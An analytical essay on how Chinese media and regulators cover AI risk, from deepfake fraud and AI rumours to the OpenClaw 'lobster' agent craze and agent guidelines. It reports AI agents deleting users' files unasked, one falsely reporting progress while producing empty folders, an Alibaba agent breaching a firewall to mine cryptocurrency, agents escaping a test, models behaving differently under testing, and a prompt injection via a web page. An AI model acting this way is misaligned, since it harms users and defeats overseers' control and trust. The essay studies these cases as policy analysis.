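Some Chinese scholars make a broader argument than the claim that Anthropic wants to sell its models. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University asks why governments that agree on a threat to human survival go back to competing as soon as the conference ends. Dong suggests that defining the risk has become part of the competition. Nobody can measure the dangers of AI the way physicists measure the blast of a nuclear bomb, so each government can emphasise a danger that suits it.

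In Dong's account, Americans talk about existential risk from the most advanced models, which presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an indispensable partner in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthiness, where they have experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western leadership. Companies also define safety to their advantage when they promote the tests on which they score well. Whoever persuades others to adopt their definition of AI safety gains influence over technical standards, markets and diplomacy.

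This is more even-handed than most newspaper commentary, because Dong includes China among the countries with something to gain. It also helps explain why Chinese officials prefer to discuss AI risk at the United Nations, where every country has a voice, rather than on terms set by an American company. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like in practice while America restricts China's access to computing power.

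But a warning can be true even when whoever gives it has something to gain. Dong accepts this and writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality". Governments still need technical research, emergency plans and safeguards, whichever risks they prefer to discuss. Dong advises the public to learn to recognize the interests behind both doomsday prophecies and promises of utopia.

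Distrust of Anthropic also appears in American commentary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written for an American technology policy site, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This kind of distrust leads to a demand for public regulation and still allows discussion of the danger itself.

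Amodei made three claims that should be judged separately: AI may escape human control, companies should slow down, and America should hold China back. The third depends on a view of Chinese power, and a person can reject it and still accept the other two. The first depends on evidence about how AI systems behave, and some of that evidence, such as the tests at the government institute CAICT, comes from people with no financial stake in Anthropic. A Chinese newspaper that distrusts every American company can still report those tests, though they don't prove that AI will kill everyone.

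## What do newsrooms and platforms gain from stories of fraud, rumour and lost jobs?

Reporting how advanced models behaved in a government institute's tests requires a journalist who understands the tests and an expert with time to explain them, whereas an editor who wants a story about a cloned voice can wait for the police to post one. Reporting costs could therefore explain part of the gap in coverage, even if no official cared which story ran.

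### What each story costs

The table compares three stories that might reach the same editor. Most entries are inferred from published examples, because figures on what such stories cost or earn in China are not available.

| | AI fraud | A foreign model escapes | A Chinese model escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | An hour or two with a police notice | An hour or two with a foreign report to translate | Days, and a reporter who understands the test |
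| Sources | Police, the victim, a security company | The company's statement, foreign news, Chinese academics | A company that may not answer, foreign testers |
| Legal risk | Low if the article follows the notice | Low | Higher, especially if details are unconfirmed |
| Pictures | The victim, a face-swap demonstration | Logos and screenshots | Logos and screenshots |
| Use to readers | "Ring your friend back before you pay" | Little they can do | Little, unless they use the model |
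| Expected traffic | Very high for a striking case | High for a dramatic warning, low for a technical report | Probably high, but the attention may be unwelcome |

A police notice protects a writer from the charge of spreading rumours. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025) listed penalties at the time of up to ten days' detention for ordinary rumours and up to seven years in prison for serious cases, such as false reports of disasters or emergencies. The police might treat a false report that a Chinese AI system was out of control as an invented emergency.

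Fraud and deception are also easy to demonstrate. In March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed chatbots recommending a nonexistent wristband called "Apollo 9". Some users still received the recommendation a day later, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). Viewers could test their own chatbots, but they have no similar way to check whether a model would escape from a laboratory.

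The work required to report foreign warnings does not explain why Chinese media neglected them. The *Global Times* based its September extinction report on an Axios article, and doing so probably took little more work than rewriting a police notice. American scientists' warnings were just as easy to translate in 2023.

### The Baotou face-swap call

On Saturday 20 May 2023, police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, announced that a businessman surnamed Guo had lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes, according to BusinessLIVE's *‘Deepfake’ scam uncovered in China* (2023) and other reports. A swindler had used AI to imitate the face and voice of Guo's friend on a video call and asked for help with a deposit. On Monday the hashtag "AI fraud is breaking out" reached Weibo's trending list. By that evening a topic on avoiding such scams had 170 million views, according to Global Times' *Chinese netizens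 stay alert over AI scam* (2023). On Tuesday Yicai Global covered the case for foreign readers in *China Uncovers Country’s Largest AI Face-Swap Scam for Nearly USD610,000* (2023).

On Wednesday 21ST, a newspaper for language learners, turned the case into an English lesson. *AI换脸”又上热搜,有人10分钟被骗走430万!警方提醒* (2023) alternated Chinese and English paragraphs and added police advice. The Chinese text puts the call at noon on 20 April, a Thursday, while the English text, which matches the *Global Times* report, puts it on a Friday afternoon. The newspaper evidently copied these details without checking them.

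Three weeks later the police denied that there had been an outbreak. Xinhua reported that they had found fewer than ten such cases in the whole country. The Weibo topic had drawn more than 17 million views for each known case. An officer said that some reports had got typical details wrong, and that the crime took a lot of preparation because a swindler needed many pictures of a person's face, recordings of their voice, their WeChat account and a good knowledge of their friendships.

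The denial gave newspapers another article to write. On 28 June the *Qilu Evening News* printed it with advice on spotting a fake face, such as looking for misaligned teeth and eyes that seldom blink. *Xinmin Weekly* had meanwhile asked why AI fraud succeeded so often. Its expert co-founded RealAI, which works on deepfake detection and so may gain from public concern about deepfakes.

Although the alarm was premature, AI-driven scams were a real danger. By July 2026, the OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Cause Financial Harm in China* listed incidents including identity theft during online job interviews and romance scams that used deepfake videos.

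### Eleven fen an article

Some self-media authors make money by inventing news. In March 2026 Shanghai police arrested two people, surnamed Liang and Guo, who had used AI to rewrite and invent stories about car companies. Huanqiu, the *Global Times*'s Chinese website, reported that they had published more than 700,000 articles and earned over 80,000 yuan. That is about 0.11 yuan per article.

The pair could produce more than 100 articles in five minutes, and their articles drew 80 million views in total, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Each article averaged only about 115 views, and the pair earned roughly one yuan per thousand views. At that rate, a reporter who spent a week on one article and needed to earn 2,000 yuan from it would have to attract two million views.

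Liang and Guo made their money from rewards that platforms paid for "original" articles. Only new users qualified, so they obtained about 4,000 accounts and abandoned each one when its rewards fell. They posted between one and six in the morning, when platforms supervised content less closely. A police officer explained how AI could turn a battery fire after a collision into a better story by leaving out the collision, so that the car appeared to burst into flames while driving normally.

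Huanqiu criticised the platforms for rewarding original content without an effective way to tell human work from AI rewriting. Before the police intervened, the platforms had paid very little for material that drew 80 million views, though they also risked complaints from the carmakers.

Some people learn from one another how to attract traffic with AI. A woman surnamed Dong, whose invented story caused a local panic, had joined online writing groups where members shared tips on doing this, China Daily reported in June 2026. The police said she had assumed that what AI wrote was true.

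A false story that spreads also gives honest newsrooms material for accurate articles. In February 2025, self-media accounts claimed that 5.2 percent of Chinese people born in the 1980s had died. A Shanghai fact-checking site refuted the figure, CCTV suggested that an AI had miscalculated it, and police detained three people. The CAC later included the rumour in a list of typical cases, which Sixth Tone reported.

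The same list included an invented ban on food delivery in Guangzhou. A group in Sichuan had misrepresented new rules on electric bicycles to attract online traffic, and delivery riders worried about losing their work. The rumour was about food delivery, but it became a story about AI harm because AI had written it. People can use AI to invent rumours about any subject, from car batteries to fruit sellers, so the supply of stories about AI rumours can grow very quickly. Stories about loss of control have no comparable source, because a made-up report of an AI escaping human control would only be another AI rumour.

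Newsrooms also get fooled by AI-generated misinformation. In July 2025, several outlets reported that DeepSeek had apologised to the actor Wang Yibo, but a chatbot had generated the apology, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025).

### How Chinese journalists see AI

*Navigating the AI Hype* (Joanne Kuai, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese journalists from February to September 2024. Most thought of AI as a set of tools, such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi, that could save time and money at work. One complained that "most outputs read like bullshit", and another had to check everything because the programs made up facts. But several also compared AI to the steam engine or electricity. Seeing AI as a flawed tool or a new industrial revolution does not lead naturally to a story about machines that seize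 control.

The journalists did not accept that their coverage was hype. Kuai uses the media scholar Peter Vasterman's definition of media hype as a wave of news that feeds on itself. The journalists said they wrote about AI when something happened, such as a summit, a product launch, a case of misuse or a new regulation. One television journalist argued that empty hype could not have kept AI so prominent for so long.

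The Baotou case is a good reason to doubt that this describes the whole press. After the police notice, reporters found similar cases, including a man in Changzhou who had lost 6,000 yuan, and many warned of a "wave" of AI fraud that the police then denied. It looks very much as if coverage prompted more coverage, although Weibo users did much of the amplifying.

Still, if reporters tend to wait for events, that would help explain why they cover catastrophic risk so little. Until July 2026, they had few loss-of-control events to report, and mostly had forecasts and warnings instead. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, reporters had a date, a victim and two company statements, and they covered the break-in.

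Kuai's interviewees described several roles for themselves. As "loyal facilitators" they supported national policy and stressed the benefits of AI. In their "service" role they gave readers practical help, and in their "civic" role they informed public debate. They also criticised AI, but had less room to act as watchdogs. One journalist at a local branch of a national news agency combined the facilitator and service roles, taking a positive view of AI in general but also interviewing police and technology companies for an article on how to recognise fake videos.

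Another journalist, at a national broadcaster's online division, heard some experts at forums say AI was far from human abilities, while others called safety an immediate concern. The journalist could not tell who was right and might leave out views that seemed "overly radical or potentially false". This is an ordinary newsroom problem, because a forecast about superintelligence is much harder to check than a bank transfer. Because the most alarming experts are usually the easiest to leave out, this caution particularly limits coverage of catastrophic risk.

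Fifteen of the 18 journalists interviewed worked for national, provincial or municipal outlets, two worked for private media and one was a freelancer. The interviews are therefore better evidence about official and semi-official newsrooms than about outlets that depend on traffic for revenue.

### Investigations that took more than a police notice

Ji, Kuai and Zamith (2024) report in *Scrutinizing Algorithms* that about half of the 23 investigations Sixth Tone summarised came from outlets that had built their reputations before the internet, and the rest from newer digital ones. Three of the 2023 headlines were about lost work, including "AI is really about to make me unemployed". Another investigation described workers behind ChatGPT who earned 3,000 yuan a month.

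The methods were mostly old-fashioned and took time. Lai Youxuan of *People* magazine first approached delivery riders resting by the road, but many either suspected that the platforms had sent her or left when an order arrived. She then looked for riders online. Engineers at the delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me mostly refused to speak, citing confidentiality.

*Half Moon Talk*, a current affairs magazine, ran a cheaper test. Its reporter ordered the same taxi ride on several phones and found that the estimate was higher on an iPhone in five of 12 tests. The difference was often less than half a yuan, and 12 tests are too few to prove discrimination, but readers could understand the method and repeat it.

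Ji and colleagues found some of the investigations near the top of search results ranked partly by popularity. The investigations are therefore a poor sample of Chinese journalism, but their ranking shows that careful reporting on everyday harm can attract readers. The survey found hardly any scrutiny of how the state uses AI. The journalists criticised private companies and presented regulation as the remedy.

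Few newsrooms can afford much investigative work on AI. Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Journalists, An Uphill Battle to Scrutinize AI* reports that people with the technical skills to do it are scarce and expensive, while newsrooms spend more on apps and social media accounts. A reporter can find out how an algorithm affects delivery riders by talking to them, but would need access to a model, and probably a specialist's help, to learn whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

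### Can a reporter offend a technology company?

Reporters who cover AI depend on AI companies for interviews and technical information, and a company that dislikes an article can refuse to talk next time. A technology journalist at a private outlet told Kuai that Chinese technology companies are wary of the media, and that after negative coverage their public relations staff would immediately contact the reporter and try to get the story withdrawn.

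Journalists in Kuai's study also said that some media may have received investment from the companies they report on. Before using inside information about a large technology company, the technology journalist usually asked a supervisor whether the story could cause trouble. The newsroom can drop a good story at that point, even if no official or advertiser has called.

There is less evidence on advertising. Sixth Tone reports that newsrooms increasingly ask journalists to help with business, including finding corporate clients. A reporter who hopes to sign up an AI company as a client has a reason not to anger it. According to Lingua Sinica, speakers at the March 2026 media forum in Zhengzhou discussed official propaganda and corporate publicity as if they were one activity. But none of this shows that an advertiser has stopped a story about losing control of AI, or how much money would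 be at stake.

If commercial pressure from AI companies matters, it should also reduce stories about everyday harms that the companies themselves cause, such as unfair prices or exhausting delivery deadlines. Stories about swindlers are the safest commercially, because the technology company can appear as the expert who helps readers spot the fake. Dependence on AI companies therefore has a more direct effect on whom newspapers blame than on whether they favour stories about present harms over future ones.

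### What commerce explains about China

Commercial media in other countries also cover present harms more than extinction risk, so a preference for stories with identifiable victims can't explain anything peculiar to Chinese coverage. Small budgets and dependence on technology companies for readers can't explain it either, because newspapers elsewhere have both.

Warnings of catastrophe attract an audience too, so the market does not always favour everyday harm. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had as many views as the Weibo topic about scams in 2023, though a single post and a Weibo topic are not strictly comparable. Kuai notes that journalists who want to entertain may sensationalise "doomsday scenarios" to increase engagement. If Chinese editors had followed traffic alone, they would probably have published many more warnings of catastrophe before 2026.

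A risk more specific to China is that a publication can lose much of its distribution over a political mistake. *Sanlian Life Weekly* produced four of the 23 investigations, more than any other established title. In 2025 the CAC removed it from the list of sources that news sites may republish. Its AI stories may have had nothing to do with the decision, but an editor elsewhere could still conclude that critical reporting is expensive to produce and can bring penalties if the authorities object. Publishing police notices avoids both the expense and the risk.

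Daniela Stockmann argues in *Media Commercialization and Authoritarian Rule in China* that money and Party control can work together, and that market-based media help keep one-party regimes stable. Readers tend to see commercial papers as more independent than Party ones, so an official message can be more persuasive in a commercial paper. In an earlier article, *Remote Control* (2011), Stockmann and Gallagher included the media, along with courts, among the institutions that help authoritarian governments last.

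The Baotou story fits Stockmann's argument well. The police wanted people to be careful with video calls, and newspapers wanted readers. The same article served both aims, so officials did not have to order anyone to print it. An article about a dangerous Chinese model might also attract readers, but it would be much less useful to officials.

Some observers instead expected markets to weaken government control of the media, because competition for advertising made Chinese journalists pay more attention to what audiences wanted (CIMA, 2015). *China's New Media Dilemma* (2019), also published by CIMA, an American centre that supports independent media, argued that privately financed new media had responded to market incentives by quietly shielding users from some censorship. It also warned that tighter control under Xi Jinping threatened these gains.

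Commercial incentives and official concern for stability conflict over rumours and lost jobs. Platform rewards encouraged Liang and Guo to frighten car buyers, and the police arrested them for it. A headline about unemployment can attract anxious office workers, but officials would rather those workers read about retraining. Commercial incentives can therefore explain some alarming job stories that officials would discourage for the sake of stability.

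## Could concern about everyday harm later carry concern about catastrophe?

Chinese newsrooms have good reasons to keep publishing stories about AI fraud, rumours and job losses. Readers of these stories may gradually come to demand safer AI, which would help prepare them for graver dangers, or they may only learn to avoid particular harms such as phone scams.

Sociologists who study protest movements call the first possibility frame bridging. Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, drew on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. They argued that people join a movement only if their own view of a problem fits the movement's, and they identified four ways to achieve that fit:

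- Frame bridging links two compatible issues that were separate. A scientist might tell people who worry about faulty AI products that the same careless testing could release a system nobody can stop.
- Frame amplification strengthens a belief people already hold, such as the belief that machines should obey.
- Frame extension widens a movement's aims to include its audience's concerns. A group worried about extinction might also campaign against layoffs.
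- Frame transformation replaces an old understanding of a problem with a new one.

Bridging requires less change from people than transformation, because they can keep what they already believe. In the late 1980s, for example, West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their cause to those of peace, environmental and women's groups. But bridging works only if both sides roughly agree about what is wrong.

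The theory describes movements that recruit openly, but the Chinese authorities restrict independent organising. Journalists, scientists and officials would therefore have to make most of the links between everyday harm and catastrophe. Concern could also spread within the government if an agency that deals with everyday harm later used its staff and powers against AI that escapes control.

### What everyday harm could help to build

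People who have lost money to a cloned voice may want the government to check AI products before companies release them. Once the public expects such checks, adding a test for deception is a small step. The American and British experiments on AI headlines give no reason to think that people cannot worry about both everyday harm and catastrophe.

Some agencies already deal with both kinds of danger. In March 2026 CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, published advice for ordinary users of AI agents on protecting their laptops. Six months earlier, as Sheehan and Singer note, it had released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with the standards committee TC260. That framework discusses emergency shutdowns.

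The government research institute CAICT first released its AI safety benchmark in 2024 to cover harmful content, resistance to attack and safe applications. On 10 February 2026 it added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, AI Safety in China reported. This is good evidence that a testing programme for familiar harms can grow to cover graver ones. It is weak evidence about public opinion, since specialists could have made the change without any public demand.

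Other tools could make the same move, though each has a weakness:

| Tool | Use against everyday harm | Possible use against loss of control | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | Exposing a fake picture of a flood | Tracing posts by an escaped agent | The agent could remove the labels |
| Filing before launch | Checking a chatbot's answers | Testing for deception and resistance to shutdown | A model may behave better when it detects a test |
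| Incident reports and recalls | Withdrawing a faulty product | Spotting and stopping an escape early | Nobody can recall copies that users have downloaded |
| Limits on permissions | Stopping an agent from deleting files | Keeping an agent away from networks and money | Users relax the limits to get more work done |

Of the four measures, labelling is the least useful against loss of control, although Chinese regulators have moved fastest on it. Filing is more promising, but the current standard for chatbots leaves out an earlier warning about AI that deceives people or copies itself.

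### Why an arrest can end the story

A typical fraud story presents AI as a neutral tool and blames the person who misused it, which implies that the remedy is better policing. A reader who accepts this account cannot simply extend it to loss of control over AI, which involves no guilty user. The reader would have to understand the problem differently, a change Snow and colleagues call frame transformation, and more stories about arrested swindlers would make that harder.

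Some everyday harms do raise questions about the AI system itself. *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (Xin and Wang, 2026), an article for a Xinhua research institute, discusses China's first criminal convictions of AI service providers over pornographic content. The two defendants ran an app called Alien Chat and had written its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers. One dispute was whether those prompts had caused the explicit conversations. Experts also disagree about whether a provider can avoid liability by blaming a defect in the model.

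Xin and Wang point out that a model may not produce the same output twice, so investigators struggle to reconstruct what happened and decide who was responsible. Investigators of an escaped agent would have the same difficulty, and better methods of reconstruction would help in both kinds of case. But most of the article's remedies, such as watermarks, faster takedowns and legal aid for victims, suit cases in which a person makes or spreads harmful content, and would do little to stop an agent that misbehaved without being told to.

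### The lobsters

A more promising link between the two concerns appeared in early 2026, when people across China began "raising lobsters". The lobsters were copies of OpenClaw, a free AI agent with a red lobster as its logo. Retirees and office workers queued to install it. OpenClaw can operate a user's computer, answer email or sort files when given instructions in ordinary language. Dozens of Chinese companies released similar tools within weeks, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026). *Why China is raising lobsters*, by Fowler, Dicker and Zhang, reports that at least four municipalities offered subsidies to companies building on OpenClaw.

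The lobsters soon caused problems for some users. A Shanghai consultant surnamed Luo told The Wire China that he had asked QClaw, Tencent's version, to organise his files into two folders. It permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports for his clients. The overseas edition of *People's Daily* described how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched an out-of-control (失控) lobster delete more than 200 of her emails. Sun Xuefeng, the chief executive of a technology company, asked a lobster to build an online forum. It reported progress at each step, so Sun assumed all was well, but it produced only empty folders.

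In these three cases the agent itself did the damage, so arresting a swindler could not have solved them. That makes them much closer to loss of control than a fraud story is. Xinmin (2026) joked that people who gave their lobsters too much trust and power sometimes received "revenge" (报复) instead of gratitude, which made the agent the culprit.

Other lobster stories involved ordinary crime. One user left the agent exposed to the internet and card details saved in the browser, and a thief charged purchases to the card. The police ministry's cybersecurity centre examined 3,016 plug-ins, which give the agent extra abilities, and found malicious code in 336. Some users ran up large bills because the agent kept working in the background. Cao and Jiang reported in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that by March, people who had paid to have the agent installed were paying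 again to have it removed.

Even when the agent had acted by itself, people often blamed the user. Sun decided that the real problem was a failure to understand the lobster, not that the lobster was unreliable. A security manager at Tencent told the overseas edition that the risks came mainly from excessive permissions and malicious plug-ins, not from the technology itself. The newspaper concluded that the user's safety awareness and digital skills mattered most. The coverage was again treating the tool as neutral and the user as careless, although there was no criminal in Sun's story.

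The advice behind this conclusion is sensible, since users who tested the agent in isolation, gave it few permissions and approved risky steps themselves had far less trouble. But an agent needs permission to change files in order to sort them, a problem the newspaper called the "lobster paradox". A company that installs such software for retirees also cannot reasonably expect them to know which permissions are dangerous.

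The lobsters were also far from catastrophic. Luo's tool only malfunctioned, since he could have stopped it by switching off the computer. An agent at Alibaba came closer to catastrophe. Fowler and colleagues report that it got past the company's firewall during internal research and began mining cryptocurrency. Like the AI in TC260's scenario, it had acquired money-making resources that nobody had told it to seek.

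### From the March warnings to the May guidelines

CNCERT issued its first alert about OpenClaw on 10 March. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* that CNCERT called the default security settings "extremely fragile". For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page and trick an agent that read the page into revealing a computer's system keys.

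On 13 March the police ministry's centre warned that many OpenClaw installations were directly exposed to the internet, according to China Services Info's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on dedicated devices. The state security ministry warned that someone could hijack an OpenClaw agent to spread disinformation or commit fraud. Regulators also barred employees of government agencies and state-owned companies from deploying the software.

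Most of these warnings concerned outsiders who might take over the agent, but one of the four hazards on CNCERT's list was that the agent might misinterpret its user. *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice on a Chinese university's website, explained that OpenClaw could ignore or misread an instruction and then delete email, business data or passwords, or send them to outsiders. It added that such errors were especially noticeable with smaller or older models.

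That detail suggests that concern about everyday harm may not lead to concern about catastrophe. If an agent deletes files because its model is too weak, a stronger model is part of the remedy, so a person could conclude from the lobsters that AI needs more development. But a stronger model may also be harder to stop, which is why people fear losing control.

On 8 May the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued China's first policy document specifically on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates it in full. In the document's eighth item, the agencies tell developers to guard against data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms, system vulnerabilities and loss of operational control. They therefore list loss of control alongside ordinary engineering and security problems.

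The English translations suggest slightly different dangers. Geopolitechs' "loss of operational control" could describe a hacker seizing a user's agent. "Operational loss of control", the version in The Straits Times, sounds more like an agent going out of control on its own. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) supports the second reading. In it, an official told reporters that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had brought privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控).

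The spread of OpenClaw may not explain why loss of control is on the list. The Framework had adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle before most Chinese people had heard of OpenClaw. The CAC official did not mention OpenClaw either, and presented the document as part of the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. *People's Daily* did suggest a link in a commentary on why the rules had come out then. It wrote that the wide use of OpenClaw and similar agents in 2026 had exposed new dangers, such as agents launching cyberattacks when someone gave them the right instructions.

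Most plausibly, officials took the idea from the Framework and treated it as urgent because of the lobster craze. The guidelines came only two months after CNCERT's first alert, so officials had recent mishaps in mind. Still, they might have issued a very similar document without the craze, because the government was already promoting agents and needed rules for them.

Several measures in the guidelines would help against harms beyond file deletion. Developers must separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission and decisions the agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators can require filing, testing and product recalls. The guidelines also propose registering agents with digital identities so that investigators could trace a misbehaving agent to its developer or owner, although an agent that copied itself would be unlikely to register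 the copies.

Office work and daily entertainment belong to the lower-risk group, where the guidelines rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms and industry. Luo's lost reports would probably fall into this group. The mishaps that ordinary people experienced therefore led to the lightest supervision for the products they used, while the stronger regulatory tools went to hospitals, banks and other places where a failure could do more damage. That division makes sense, but it means the public will seldom see the stronger tools at work.

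Geopolitechs observes that the guidelines do not centre on catastrophic risk. Many Chinese experts think that American scenarios assume agents with "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", and argue that people can always cap an agent's computing power, money and access, or shut it down. Experience with the lobster agents seems to confirm this, since users who kept their agents' permissions tight did well. But such limits protect people only if the agent cannot get round them, and Alibaba's agent had got through a firewall. Two months after the guidelines came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test.

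OpenClaw, the agent nicknamed the "lobster", could have linked the two concerns, but it had also begun to lose users. Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reported on 1 September that a Chinese technology outlet had called the lobster a "relic of the past". People had given up on it largely because it was hard to use and expensive to run, rather than because they feared it. A week later, the warnings from Anthropic's researchers reached Chinese news apps. According to Gelonghui's summary, when the state security minister mentioned lobsters that month, he put them under data leaks and remote hijacking and did not discuss agents that act by themselves.

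### Smog and climate policy

An everyday harm has helped a more distant cause in China before. On 12 January 2013, the American embassy in Beijing measured 886 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, about 35 times the World Health Organization's daily guideline at the time. Anyone in the city could see and smell the pollution. Newspapers covered it heavily, and in September the government published a plan that set limits on coal and targets for cleaner air. Premier Li Keqiang declared "war" on pollution in March 2014.

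Burning coal also produces carbon dioxide, so measures against smog could slow climate change. In November 2014 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced climate targets together, and China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. In 2018 the government moved responsibility for climate policy into the environment ministry, so the same ministry handled both smog and climate change. Two years later Xi promised carbon neutrality by 2060.

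Smog probably made these steps easier, but it did not start Chinese climate policy. The government had already promised in 2009 to emit less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output. It also had other reasons to favour cleaner energy, such as wanting to import less oil and to sell solar panels and electric cars. No similar industry stands to gain from slowing AI development, although companies that sell safety tests might gain from stricter checks.

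Whether action on smog also cut carbon dioxide depended partly on the remedy. Closing a city's coal boiler reduced both, while installing a scrubber at a power station removed sulphur from its smoke but did not reduce its carbon dioxide emissions. Fine-particle pollution fell by more than a third between 2013 and 2020, yet China emitted more carbon dioxide in 2023 than in 2013. In AI, labelling a fake video is like installing a scrubber, because it treats the visible harm and leaves the model unchanged. Requiring a developer to show that it can shut an agent down is more like closing the boiler.

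Public concern about smog also became risky when one person's film gave it a focus. In February 2015 the former television journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog that drew more than 100 million views within days. People's Daily Online helped promote it at first, but within about a week Chinese video sites had removed it. The government kept its clean-air policy but stopped the national discussion. If concern about everyday AI harm grew into concern about catastrophe, the outcome could be similar, with stricter rules but little public debate about why they exist.

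The comparison is weakest on timing. People had breathed smog for years before policy changed, and hospitals and monitoring stations could measure its effects. Climate change was harder to see, but scientists had long records of rising temperatures. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, the public would have no comparable period in which to watch the harm grow and ask for a remedy. People can see only smaller failures beforehand, and they have to be persuaded that these resemble the larger one. That is harder than with smog, because a bad day has more of the same particles as a mild one, while a program that misreads an instruction may have little in common with one that deceives its makers.

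### Delivery riders and rules for algorithms

The second precedent is closer to AI because an algorithm caused the harm. In September 2020, *People* magazine published a report on delivery riders, and many who read it had seen a rider run a red light. The report cited Shanghai police figures showing that a rider was killed or injured every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017.

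Ele.me responded within a day by promising a button that would let customers give a rider five or ten extra minutes. Critics complained that the company was shifting its responsibility to customers, much as later advice on lobsters placed responsibility on users. In July 2021, seven government and labour bodies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to ensure they earned at least the minimum wage.

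National rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. One article requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. The rules also require companies to file certain algorithms with the CAC, and the 2023 rules on generative AI applied the same filing procedure to chatbot makers. A filing procedure from the years of concern about delivery apps is therefore now part of how China checks its AI models.

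The riders deserve only limited credit. Party media had been attacking news apps since 2017 for letting algorithms choose what people read. The filing duty applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, so it was designed mainly for news feeds. The article about workers remained largely confined to its original problem, while the filing duty, a tool for political control, was later extended to AI models. Sheehan and Singer's judgement that content control has driven China's binding AI rules fits this history well.

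As with smog, the harm to riders had already happened. Riders could describe their injuries, reporters could find them at the roadside, and companies could grant a few more minutes per delivery at modest cost. Loss of control has no victims yet, and a serious response to warnings about it might delay companies' development by months. The riders had also complained that software controlled them too much. Better pay and longer delivery times addressed that complaint without requiring anyone to consider the possibility that nobody controls the software.

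### How to recognise a bridge

Researchers could start by checking past news coverage. If concern about everyday harm was beginning to lead to concern about catastrophe in 2026, some Chinese reports on the July break-in at Hugging Face should have mentioned the "lobster" agents, and later stories about faulty agents should have mentioned the break-in. The articles should also blame how companies build agents instead of telling users to be more careful. An article that only lists everyday and catastrophic harms together would be weak evidence. The November *Qiushi* essay, for example, moves from deepfakes to human survival without showing that one leads to the other.

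The source of the wording would help show whether concern about everyday harm had grown into concern about catastrophe or officials had promoted the connection. If editors wrote about agents and human control only in the days after a leader's speech, and used the leader's phrases, the connection probably came from officials. If a local reporter began with a consultant's missing files and went on to ask whether anyone could stop a more capable agent, readers' experience would be playing a larger part.

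An experiment could test whether this link persuades people. Researchers could randomly assign Chinese adults to read about a voice-cloning fraud, a lobster agent that a hacker hijacked, a lobster agent that deleted files by itself, or something unrelated to AI. They could then ask how likely AI is to escape human control, and whether companies should have to prove they can shut a model down before they are allowed to release it. If the link depends on the AI acting by itself, the third story should raise both perceived risk and support for the requirement more than the first two. If all three AI stories raise them equally, people are probably becoming more worried about AI in general.

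In government, the clearest sign would be regulators using a familiar tool for a new purpose, such as recalling an agent because it resisted shutdown, or adding a pass mark for honesty towards testers to the standard for chatbots. TC260 has already followed the guidelines with more detailed advice on deploying and using agents, issued on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's regulation database entry *China*. If later standards only add longer lists of safe settings for users, concern about these agents will have made them safer but achieved little else.
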